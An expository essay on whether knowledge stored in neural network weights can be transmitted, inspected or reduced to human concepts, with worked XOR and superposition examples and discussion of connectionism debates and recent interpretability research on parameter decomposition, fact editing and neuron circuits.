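# Knowledge in neural network weights and knowledge in words: can what a network learns be transmitted, inspected or reduced to human concepts?

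## The same knowledge as numbers and as a rule

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps of multiplication and addition. Programmers decide how the steps are connected, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers the program multiplies by. It adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Networks can translate, recognise faces and play Go, so in an ordinary sense they have learned a good deal about languages, faces and Go, and this knowledge is stored in the numbers that training adjusted.

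People mostly pass on knowledge in another form, as statements, rules and explanations. Researchers have disputed how the two forms relate since at least the 1980s, when connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units with adjustable connections, argued with those who modelled it as the handling of symbols by explicit rules. The dispute tends to mix three questions: whether anyone can pass on what a network has learned to another network or to a person, whether anyone can find out what it has learned by looking inside it, and whether an account in human concepts can replace it. A network with two inputs is enough to show that these questions are different.

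### Weights, activations and layers

The smallest part of a network is a unit. It takes in some numbers x1 to xn, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with one further constant, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The unit then puts z through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A very common choice is max(0, z), known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and bias 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, z is 0.87. With ReLU, the unit's output, called its activation, is also 0.87.

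Weights and activations are easy to confuse because both are numbers. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the network computes new activations for each input. The term "weights" usually includes the biases, and "parameters" covers both.

A layer is a row of units that all read the same inputs. Their activations form a vector, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. The layers between the first input and the final output are called hidden layers. Training runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. Training repeats these steps many times, and nobody specifies what the hidden units should compute.

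A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. From these vectors it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the program picks "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Repeating this produces whole paragraphs. In the main phase of training, the procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

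The hidden layers lie between the embeddings and the prediction. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. Each token has a vector, and each layer adds two updates to it. An attention module computes one by bringing in information from other positions in the text, and a block of ordinary units computes the other by transforming what is already in the vector. After any layer, the vector is therefore the token's embedding plus all the updates so far. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

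### How a direction can stand for a property

A vector of d numbers marks a point in a space of d dimensions. The same kind of weighted sum that a unit computes also gives how far that point lies along a given direction. For the activation vector (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6·3 + 0.8·1 = 2.6. If this figure were high whenever the text was in French and near zero otherwise, the direction would stand for "the text is in French", although neither unit does so alone. A researcher could also push the vector along the direction. Adding twice (0.6, 0.8) gives (4.2, 2.6), which lies 4.6 along the direction, and if the direction matters to the computation, the model's output should shift toward French.

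The claim that networks represent concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are best represented by directions, from a weak version, in which some are. They find good support for the weak version. They list representations that need curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces as evidence against the strong version, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. A network may also use more directions than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

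### One rule, two networks

The rule "exactly one of the two inputs is on" is called exclusive or, or XOR. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simple kind then in use cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the plane of inputs with one straight line. If 1 means on and 0 means off, no straight line has (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. A network with a hidden layer of two units can compute XOR.

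Network A is the solution that Jurafsky and Martin print, after an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and others (they put one more ReLU on the output, which makes no difference for these four inputs):

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

Network B has the same layout and other numbers:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- output = h1 + h2

| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output | Exactly one on? |
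|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Networks A and B give the same output in every row, but their hidden activations differ in some. In A, h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 comes on only when both are. The output is the count, minus two if both are on. In B, h1 is on when only the first input is on, and h2 is on when only the second is. The output is their sum. A reader who has only the sentence "exactly one of the two inputs is on" cannot tell which procedure produced the answer.

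Other networks compute the same function as A and B. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving the weight on its output doesn't change the function, so A alone has infinitely many numerical variants. These differences are harmless because every variant goes through the same steps. A and B go through different steps, as an intervention (a deliberate change to the inside of the network) shows. If h2 is held at 0 in both networks, A's answer for (1, 1) rises from 0 to 2 and its other three answers don't change. B's answer for (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0, and its answer for (1, 1) stays the same.

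The networks also differ on inputs outside the table. For the input (0.5, 0.5), A gives 1 and B gives 0. The rule doesn't cover half-on inputs, and a network's four correct answers are no evidence of what it will do with a different kind of input. Such differences matter in practice with large models. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on features that generalise and the other on shortcuts that fail in new conditions.

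### Concepts and features

A concept is a distinction that a person or system can reuse to sort cases. "Both inputs are on" is a concept, and so are "dog" and "verb". Barez and colleagues similarly define a concept as a unit of information that can be identified again in different contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no natural human description. A feature is a property of the input that a particular network encodes in its activations, often as a direction. A concept may correspond to a feature in one network but not in another.

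A and B illustrate the difference. "Both inputs are on" is a feature of A, carried by h2, but not of B's hidden layer, which has the activations (0, 0) both when the two inputs are on and when neither is. "Which input is on" is a feature of B but not of A, because B's hidden vector is (1, 0) when only the first input is on and (0, 1) when only the second is, whereas A's is (1, 0) in both cases. "Exactly one input is on" is a feature of both networks, but along different directions, given by their output weights, (1, −2) in A and (1, 1) in B. A person who knows the rule but looks for it in B along A's direction will get the wrong answer for the input (0, 1).

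B also shows why researchers disagree about what should count as a feature. The direction (1, −1) in its hidden layer indicates which input is on, but the output weighs h1 and h2 equally, so moving the activations from (1, 0) to (0, 1) doesn't change the output. The hidden layer therefore contains information that B doesn't use. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature to be causally relevant to what the model does with the concept, as well as present. Much of the argument over probes and sparse autoencoders, two tools for finding features, is about this difference between containing information and using it.

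### Transmission, inspection and reduction

Transmitting what a network has learned means getting a second system or a person to have it too. One way to do this for network A is to copy its nine numbers (six weights and three biases, two of which are 0) into another machine with the same layout. The copy then does everything A does, including answering 1 for (0.5, 0.5), and nobody has to understand how it works. Developers do the same on a larger scale when they publish a language model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, but copying the weights doesn't teach them what any single weight is for. The other way is to state the rule, which a person can understand at once, apply, and use to build a network. That network may well be B, because the rule states what A and B have in common.

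Inspection means finding out what a network has learned by examining its weights or activations. Even in the example, with its short equations and four-row table, more than one reading is possible. One person may report that h1 in A counts the inputs that are on, and another that it signals "at least one is on". Both descriptions fit the table, though the second loses the difference between 1 and 2. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR and then enumerated its possible explanations. By cutting away connections and units, they found 85 different sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly alone. For each sub-network, there were on average about 536 consistent ways to read its units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units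 that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found both algorithms, in 159 places altogether.

So many networks can follow the same rule, and there can be many accounts of how any one of them does it. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of sub-network explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. The number fell when they trained one network on several logical functions at once, at least up to four, which is some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks allow fewer competing explanations. They acknowledge that their networks are toys and that larger models might differ, though they want to see the difference demonstrated. The counts are probably better evidence about the tests than about the prospects of inspection, because a sub-network that can do the job after everything else is removed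 need not be the part that does it in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation would also have to account for the components it leaves out.

Reduction means giving an account in human concepts that can replace the network's own computation, within a stated error and over a stated range of inputs. On the four rows of the table, the rule replaces either network with no error, which can be established from the outputs alone, without inspecting the networks. If the inputs can instead take any value between 0 and 1, and an input counts as on when it is above one half, the rule fails to match each network at different inputs. For (0.6, 0.6), the rule and B both give 0, but A gives 0.8. For (0.6, 0.4), the rule and A both give 1, but B gives 0.2.

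There are better accounts that are still short. Over this whole range, B's output is exactly the distance between the two inputs, and A's output is 1 minus the distance of their sum from 1. Each account can replace its own network without loss, but doesn't fit the other. A few lines of algebra on the weights are enough to find both, so inspection leads to reduction here, but it doesn't always. Someone who had discovered only that h2 in A marks "both on", and confirmed it by intervention, would know something true about A but couldn't predict its output for (0, 1). Most findings about language models are partial in this way. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway without showing whether others contribute to the same behaviour. Copying works just as well for a network that nobody can reduce to human concepts.

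## How weights store what a network has learned

The simplest way to store knowledge about a set of things is to give each thing its own unit, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation. It is easy to understand because the network's layout mirrors that of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. Training usually produces distributed representations, and a small network from the same year shows how.

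### A network that learned two family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) uses two invented family trees, one English and one Italian. Each has 12 people arranged in the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The trees yield 104 facts, each linking a person, one of 12 relationships (such as father, aunt or nephew) and one or more other people. The network receives a person and a relationship as input and has to output whoever has that relationship to the person.

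Its input layer has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. To ask about Colin's aunts, the program turns on the units for Colin and "aunt" and leaves the others off. This coding makes all people equally similar, so it doesn't indicate who is old or who is Italian. The 24 person units feed only six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Both groups feed a layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six. That layer feeds 24 output units, one for each person.

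The six units that receive the person's identity are a bottleneck, because there are too few for each person to have one. The network therefore has to represent each person as a pattern over all six, and the patterns have to preserve the information that later layers use. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts. After 1,500 passes through them, it answered all 100 correctly.

Only one person unit is on at a time, so Hinton could read each person's pattern from the weights leaving that person's unit. One of the six hidden units mainly separated English people from Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input didn't include generations or branches, but the network learned to encode them because they help to predict the answers. Most of the units didn't distinguish nationality,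 so an English person and the Italian counterpart had very similar patterns. None of the six encoded the person's sex. Hinton attributed this to the fact that a relationship such as "aunt" determines the sex of the answer, whoever the question is about. One of the six relationship units only predicted the answer's sex.

The later layers combine features in steps that Hinton calls micro-inferences, so they don't contain a list of the 104 facts either. One micro-inference might be that if the person is old and the relationship holds between people of the same age, the answer is someone old. Each micro-inference contributes to many facts, and each fact takes several. This is why such a network can answer questions it wasn't trained on. Hinton trained it twice from different starting weights and tested it on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right the first time and three the second,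 which is encouraging, but the test was very small. Because facts share weights, training the network on something new about one person also changes what it has stored about people with similar patterns.

### Three features in two dimensions

The family-tree network saves space by finding properties that many people share. Superposition saves space even when the features have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a hidden layer of two units has to carry three features, and training gives them three directions at equal angles:

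- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. A later unit reads a feature by measuring how far the activations lie along that feature's direction.

| Features present | Activations | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
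| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each feature that is present lowers the readings for the other two by half its own strength, an effect called interference. Three directions at right angles would avoid this, but they would need three dimensions. A ReLU on each reading removes the interference when a feature occurs alone. Two equally strong features together come through at half strength, and three cancel out, leaving the same activations as no features at all. A weak feature can also disappear next to a strong one. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.3, the reading for feature 2 is −0.2, which the ReLU sets to 0.

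Superposition therefore works well when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. It also makes it hard to remove one feature without affecting others. Holding the first unit at 0 would erase feature 1, which lies entirely along that unit, but feature 2 would then give a reading of 0.75 instead of 1 when it occurs alone. The affected feature may be unrelated in meaning to the one removed, whereas in the family-tree network a change to one person mostly affects people who resemble that person.

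### The argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory stores information in this distributed way, there are no beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires belong to a mistaken theory and, like phlogiston, don't exist.

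Their first premise is that ordinary talk of beliefs carries three commitments. Beliefs are separate items, so Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs have content, and people who share a belief tend to behave alike because of what it is about. Each belief can also act separately. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both, and ordinary psychology assumes that there is a fact about which he used.

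The second premise is that some networks have no such items. Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Training ended when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set. Each answer depends on many weights, and each weight helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have fur" played a part in a particular answer.

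They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two trained networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. In an older kind of memory model, a diagram of labelled nodes and links, the new proposition would be one more node, which a researcher could point to or delete. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as indefinitely many others could, but Ramsey and colleagues find nothing that all these networks share in their weights and units. So people who believe that dogs have fur are a real kind in ordinary psychology, but can't be one in a theory stated in terms of weights.

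Different starting weights can produce widespread differences between networks without any added proposition, so the differences in this comparison don't show whether a proposition is stored in a place of its own. The two XOR networks also had different weights, although they gave the same four answers.

Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, and describe its psychology rather than just the underlying machinery, then nothing in people's heads matches the ordinary notion of belief. They say it was too early to tell whether that condition holds.

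### Where separable items could be

One reply is that the network's beliefs are patterns of activation. When the first network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units produce a pattern specific to that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a pattern lasts only while the network is processing that input. The critic can then say that the belief is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

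Another reply is that a network's weights might contain separate items that are hidden from view. A computer may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who knew the scheme could erase that sentence without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a similar scheme in the weights and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to the critic to show that this is likely.

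It is at least possible, as four weights are enough to show. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

- first output = 1.4·x1 + 0.2·x2
- second output = −0.2·x1 + 1.4·x2

The layer stores two associations. It turns the input (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 1) and the input (0.8, −0.6) into (1, −1). Each of its four weights, (1.4, 0.2, −0.2, 1.4), helps store both associations, because the weights are the sum of two sets: (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8) for the first association and (0.8, −0.6, −0.8, 0.6) for the second. The first set measures how far the input lies along (0.6, 0.8) and adds that multiple of (1, 1) to the output. The second does the same with (0.8, −0.6) and (1, −1). Subtracting the first set changes every weight but removes only the first association, so the layer gives (0, 0) for the first input and still gives (1, −1) for the second.

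So each weight can help store many items while the items remain separable, and a given input can activate one item without activating another. Here, one item can be removed without disturbing the other only because the two input directions are at right angles. A layer with more associations than dimensions can't keep all of its input directions at right angles, so removing one association would disturb others, as in the example with three features. How separable the items are in a real network has to be measured.

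### Splitting the weights of a language model

Parameter decomposition tries to find such sets of weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. There are endless ways to split a table of numbers, so the method needs criteria for a good split. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed three: the components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible.

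Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to the whole of a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each of their components reads one direction and writes one direction, like the two sets above. A matrix may have more components than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An auxiliary network learns which components matter for each token. To check that the other components are idle, the procedure searches for the combination of them whose removal changes the output most, and trains the components so that even removing that combination has little effect.

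The decomposition has about 10,000 components in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them, about 2%, for any one token. Many have a recognisable function. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another mostly to words about position in time. But the components don't match the model's built-in division of attention modules into parallel parts called heads, which researchers have usually treated as the natural units of study. In the attention layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, every component that determines where the model attends was spread across more than one head. One pair of these components directs attention to the most recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution destroys that attention in every head where it was substantial.

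The account is incomplete. When the model ran on only the components marked as needed, it predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. The components marked as unneeded also have some effect, since a longer search found combinations of them whose removal wrecked the output. The components also depend partly on chance. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) cites figures for two decompositions of the same model from different random starts. The directions of their components had an average similarity of about 0.5 to their best match, where 1 would mean identical.

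### Editing one association

Henry's forgetting about the keys suggests a more direct test, which is to remove one item from a network and see what else changes. Researchers have been editing facts in language models for several years, and a major class of methods, to which Meng and colleagues contributed in 2022, treats matrices in the blocks of ordinary units as look-up tables and overwrites one entry. These edits could change the intended fact but, as Ramsey and colleagues would have predicted, they often disturbed neighbouring facts too, and a long series of edits could degrade the whole model.

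Vigouroux and Sharkey got cleaner results by choosing the component before editing it. They studied an association from Python code, where programmers almost always follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Their method breaks into components only the parts of the model required for chosen inputs and leaves the rest as one large remainder. In a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, it found 248 components for the two prompts. Some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. Removing the components specific to one prompt erased its completion and left the model's predictions on other text virtually unchanged.

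Vigouroux and Sharkey also rewired the model. They took one component specific to the prompt "import numpy as" and one specific to "import pandas as", and swapped the directions that the two components write. The model then completed the first prompt with "pd" and the second with "np", and did the same in ordinary code. Its predictions for most other tokens hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the deletion, because the procedure doesn't train components to survive being rewired. However, they tried it on only two pairs of components, which they had picked as promising.

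For comparison, they fitted a decomposition to the two prompts alone. It reproduced both answers, but removing any of its components did heavy damage elsewhere. An edit's side effects can therefore come from dividing the weights badly, so they don't prove that the items are inseparable.

Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that the numpy case is easy because it concerns short memorised sequences with fixed endings. They expect knowledge about the world to take more work, and warn that a model may store the same thing in several places, some of which the method could miss. A broader skill was harder to isolate. In the four-layer model, they found 1,638 components that together roughly reproduce its predictions on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. Deleting them all would not remove only this skill, because the model also uses many of them for other kinds of text. Only some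 narrower components were safe to delete, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Parameter decomposition has to construct its components, whereas a network already has neurons. Neurons long seemed a poor alternative because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these researchers gave up on neurons too early. They report that a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour, can be described using relatively few neurons.

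Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They scored the neurons in the blocks of ordinary units by their effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring ones and held the rest at their average activations. About 200 of the model's around 459,000 such neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost completely, and holding only those 200 at their averages removed it almost completely. Circuits found with dictionaries were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they measured each block's output, after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before that step gave circuits about a hundred times smaller.

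Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large effect and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Rescaling a single neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of their 50 questions of this type. Lindsey and colleagues had already found the same six groups in 2025, in another model and with another method. That counts somewhat against Ramsey and colleagues' claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing in common, although the similarity is between groups of units and wouldn't appear in a comparison of single weights.

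The neurons still don't match concepts one to one. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatically generated description, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The few neurons used for one answer are also used for many others. The circuits for subject-verb agreement also leave out attention, which ran as usual during the tests and has to carry information from the subject to the verb's position.

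Ramsey and colleagues were right that single weights don't store single propositions, but too quick to infer that it makes no sense to ask which stored item produced an answer. In language models, researchers can now often answer this question by experiment, because a model uses only a small share of its components or neurons on any one input. The items they find are seldom propositions. Most are narrower than a belief, like the link from "numpy" to "np", or more general, like a response to conjunctions. Even the numpy completion relies partly on components that the model also uses for other text. Nobody has yet shown that a belief such as "dogs have fur", which a person can phrase in many ways and use in any number of inferences, is stored in its own part of the weights. The models that researchers have decomposed are also tiny compared with current commercial ones.

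## What makes knowledge symbolic, and what makes it explanatory

Knowledge is symbolic if it has discrete parts that combine by rules, and explanatory if it gives the reason something is so. An ephemeris, a table of where the planets will be on each date, is symbolic but not explanatory. Its digits combine by the rules of place value, and anyone who can read numbers can use it, copy it or spot a misprint in it, but it doesn't explain why Mars will be in one place and not another. Finding symbols in a network, or proving that it has none, therefore wouldn't show whether it has explanations.

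### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument that minds need symbols dates from 1988, when connectionism was new and popular. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that networks, like minds, have internal states that represent things, but denied that these states have the right kind of parts. In a symbolic system, the representation of "John loves the girl" contains a representation of John, much as the sentence contains the word "John". A network has units, or patterns over units, that affect one another, and in their view none of these is a constituent of another. Their argument goes like this:

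1. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Abilities with language come in such groups, and this is what they mean by calling language systematic.
2. The grouping needs an explanation. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know one of the sentences and not the other. Real speakers know both because both consist of the same parts in the same pattern: noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase.
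3. To understand a sentence is, among other things, to think the thought it expresses. So thought is systematic too.
4. The matching explanation is that the two thoughts also consist of the same parts, differently arranged.
5. Networks have no representations with such parts. So the mind is not a network at the level at which psychologists describe it, though a network might still be the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs.

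The argument doesn't assume that people can understand infinitely many sentences, a claim connectionists disputed. It also doesn't apply to vocabulary, since a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn extend it to animals, and are prepared to bet that any creature that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

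Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, object that it matters what fills the slots, because "Pancakes love Tyler" sounds odd beside "Tyler loves pancakes". But people understand the odd sentence well enough to find it odd, so step 1 still holds. Step 4 infers the only explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn could think of, so a rival explanation would weaken it. Most critics attacked step 5. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had already made many attempts to put structured representations into networks, so the two sides could not really have been disagreeing about structure.

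Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, developed one way to do it, the tensor product. Every person and every role gets a vector:

- John: (1, 1)
- the girl: (1, −1)
- the one who loves: (1, 2)
- the one who is loved: (2, −1)

To put John in the loving role, we multiply each entry of the role's vector by each entry of John's, which gives (1, 1, 2, 2). Doing the same for the girl in the other role gives (2, −2, −1, 1). The sum, (3, −1, 1, 3), represents "John loves the girl". Likewise, "the girl loves John" is (3, 1, 1, −3). A later layer can recover the lover by adding the first pair of numbers to twice the second pair. For "John loves the girl", this gives (3, −1) + 2·(1, 3) = (5, 5), which is five times John's vector. For "the girl loves John", it gives (3, 1) + 2·(1, −3) = (5, −5), which is five times the girl's. A network that can recover the lover from one sentence can therefore do so from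 the other with the same weights, even though all four units help represent every person and role.

There is some evidence that this kind of structure matters. *Systematicity* combines psychological data with simulations. It reports that people do generalise purely by structure, that two common types of early network did so less than people, and that tensor networks overcame this limitation.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that John's vector isn't present in (3, −1, 1, 3), so it can't cause anything, even though a later layer can compute it. This is probably too strict. Subtracting John's contribution and adding the girl's in the same role would change the answer to "who loves?" and leave the other role unchanged, just as one of two associations can be removed from a set of weights that stores both. A better objection is that somebody had to choose the vectors. Training might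 not produce such a scheme, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn want an architecture that makes systematicity inevitable.

They also pose a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* restates. A network that can't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a symbolic system isn't an alternative to a symbolic system.

### Rules as approximations

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, tried to escape the dilemma by arguing that a network can behave almost as if it followed symbolic rules without implementing them. The numbers in his models stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and the models belong to a level between symbolic descriptions and nerve cells. A complete and exact account of what the system does is possible only at this finer level. The symbolic rules approximate the same behaviour,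 as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. Its weights hold many soft constraints, which make some combinations of changes more likely than others, but none of these constraints is Ohm's law. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network settles on the answer that Ohm's law requires. If the question is inconsistent or time is short, it still gives a reasonable guess, whereas a program that derives its answers from the law might give none.

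An implementation would follow the rules everywhere, barring breakdowns, whereas Smolensky's networks follow them only under ideal conditions. An experimenter can look for this difference. But Smolensky could not fully support his comparison with physics at the time. Physicists can calculate when classical mechanics fails and by how much. Such calculations are also easy for the XOR rule and the two small networks, but nobody in 1988 could do them for a rule of grammar. The comparison also doesn't settle whether symbols are real, because a theory can be strictly false, as classical mechanics is, even though the things it describes, such as planets, exist.

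### The past tense

English verbs became the test case because their past tense has both a rule and exceptions. Most verbs add "-ed", but some don't, and many of these exceptions fall into loose families such as "sang", "drank" and "began". Children often say "went" at first, then "goed" as well for a while, and later only "went". The usual explanation was that children discover the rule and apply it too widely. In a 1984 passage that Fodor and Pylyshyn quote, David Rumelhart suspected instead that a single process produces both the rule-like behaviour and the exceptions.

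He and James McClelland built a network to show this in 1986. It had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer, and it represented the sound of a verb by overlapping groups of three speech sounds. They trained it to turn the sound of a verb's present form into the sound of its past form, first on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on those ten plus 410 more, most of them regular. The network learned the first irregular forms, began to produce errors such as "comed" after the new verbs were added, and then recovered. It also produced correct past tenses for many verbs it had not been trained on, although none of its units represents the rule "add -ed".

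Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique of the network in 1988. They noted that the errors began just when Rumelhart and McClelland suddenly added many regular verbs to the training, whereas children's vocabularies show no such jump. Some of the network's answers for new verbs were like nothing a child would say, such as "membled" for the past of "mail". Because it received only sounds, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Another example comes from ice hockey, where to high-stick someone is to hit them with a raised stick. The past tense is "high-sticked", not "high-stuck", because the verb comes from the noun "stick" and doesn't inherit the irregular past of the verb "to stick", although the two sound the same. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988) that this example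 was more telling than the ones he had thought of himself. Pinker and Prince concluded that speakers use a rule for regular verbs and memorize the rest.

Much of this counts only against one very simple network. A language model receives whole sentences, so it can tell "ring" from "wring". "High-sticked" is a harder case, because it shows that the past tense depends on how a word was formed as well as on how it sounds. But this concerns the information a speaker needs, and a network could in principle have that information without having a rule.

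Recent authors still disagree about whether language models have anything like a rule here. Nastase and colleagues side with Rumelhart. They argue that a language model learns that some verbs are regular and others not, but doesn't process the two classes in a fundamentally different way. It learns both from the statistics of their contexts and produces both as likely continuations. Similarly, "make" goes with almost any adjective ("he made her sad"), while "drive" goes only with adjectives for losing one's composure ("he drove her crazy"). A linguist would look for a rule, but on their account the model just stores the whole distribution. These are good reasons to think that the model learns regular and irregular forms by the same procedure, but it may still process them differently once trained, because one training procedure can produce different mechanisms for different tasks.

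Language is partly regular, as with the past-tense ending "-ed", and partly messy, as with "went" or the difference between "fast" and "swift". Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, thinks that models trained on language develop both near-discrete and fuzzy processing. Networks can do this because their units use nonlinear functions. The sigmoid, for example, outputs a graded value when its input is near zero, a value close to 0 when its input is strongly negative, and a value close to 1 when its input is strongly positive. Boleda calls a model's processing near-symbolic if a small part of the network, from a single neuron up to an attention head, is causally involved in a single linguistic construct. She finds the clearest cases in grammar.

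The neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement would meet her criterion, but so would the component for "import numpy as", which holds a memorised pair rather than a rule. Her criterion measures how localised the processing is, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn asked whether the parts recombine. For the past tense, a more direct test would be to find the components that add "-ed" to verbs the model has never seen, remove them, and check whether the model can still produce "went" but not "walked".

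### Knowing how, knowing that and knowing why

Most people who would say "high-sticked" can't explain why. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle called this sort of competence "knowing how" and distinguished it from "knowing that", which is knowledge of facts. He argued that a skilled person doesn't have to consult a rule before applying it. Consulting a rule is itself something one can do well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting a further rule, nobody could ever begin. Ryle also distinguished skills, which adjust to new circumstances, from habits, which produce the same performance each time.

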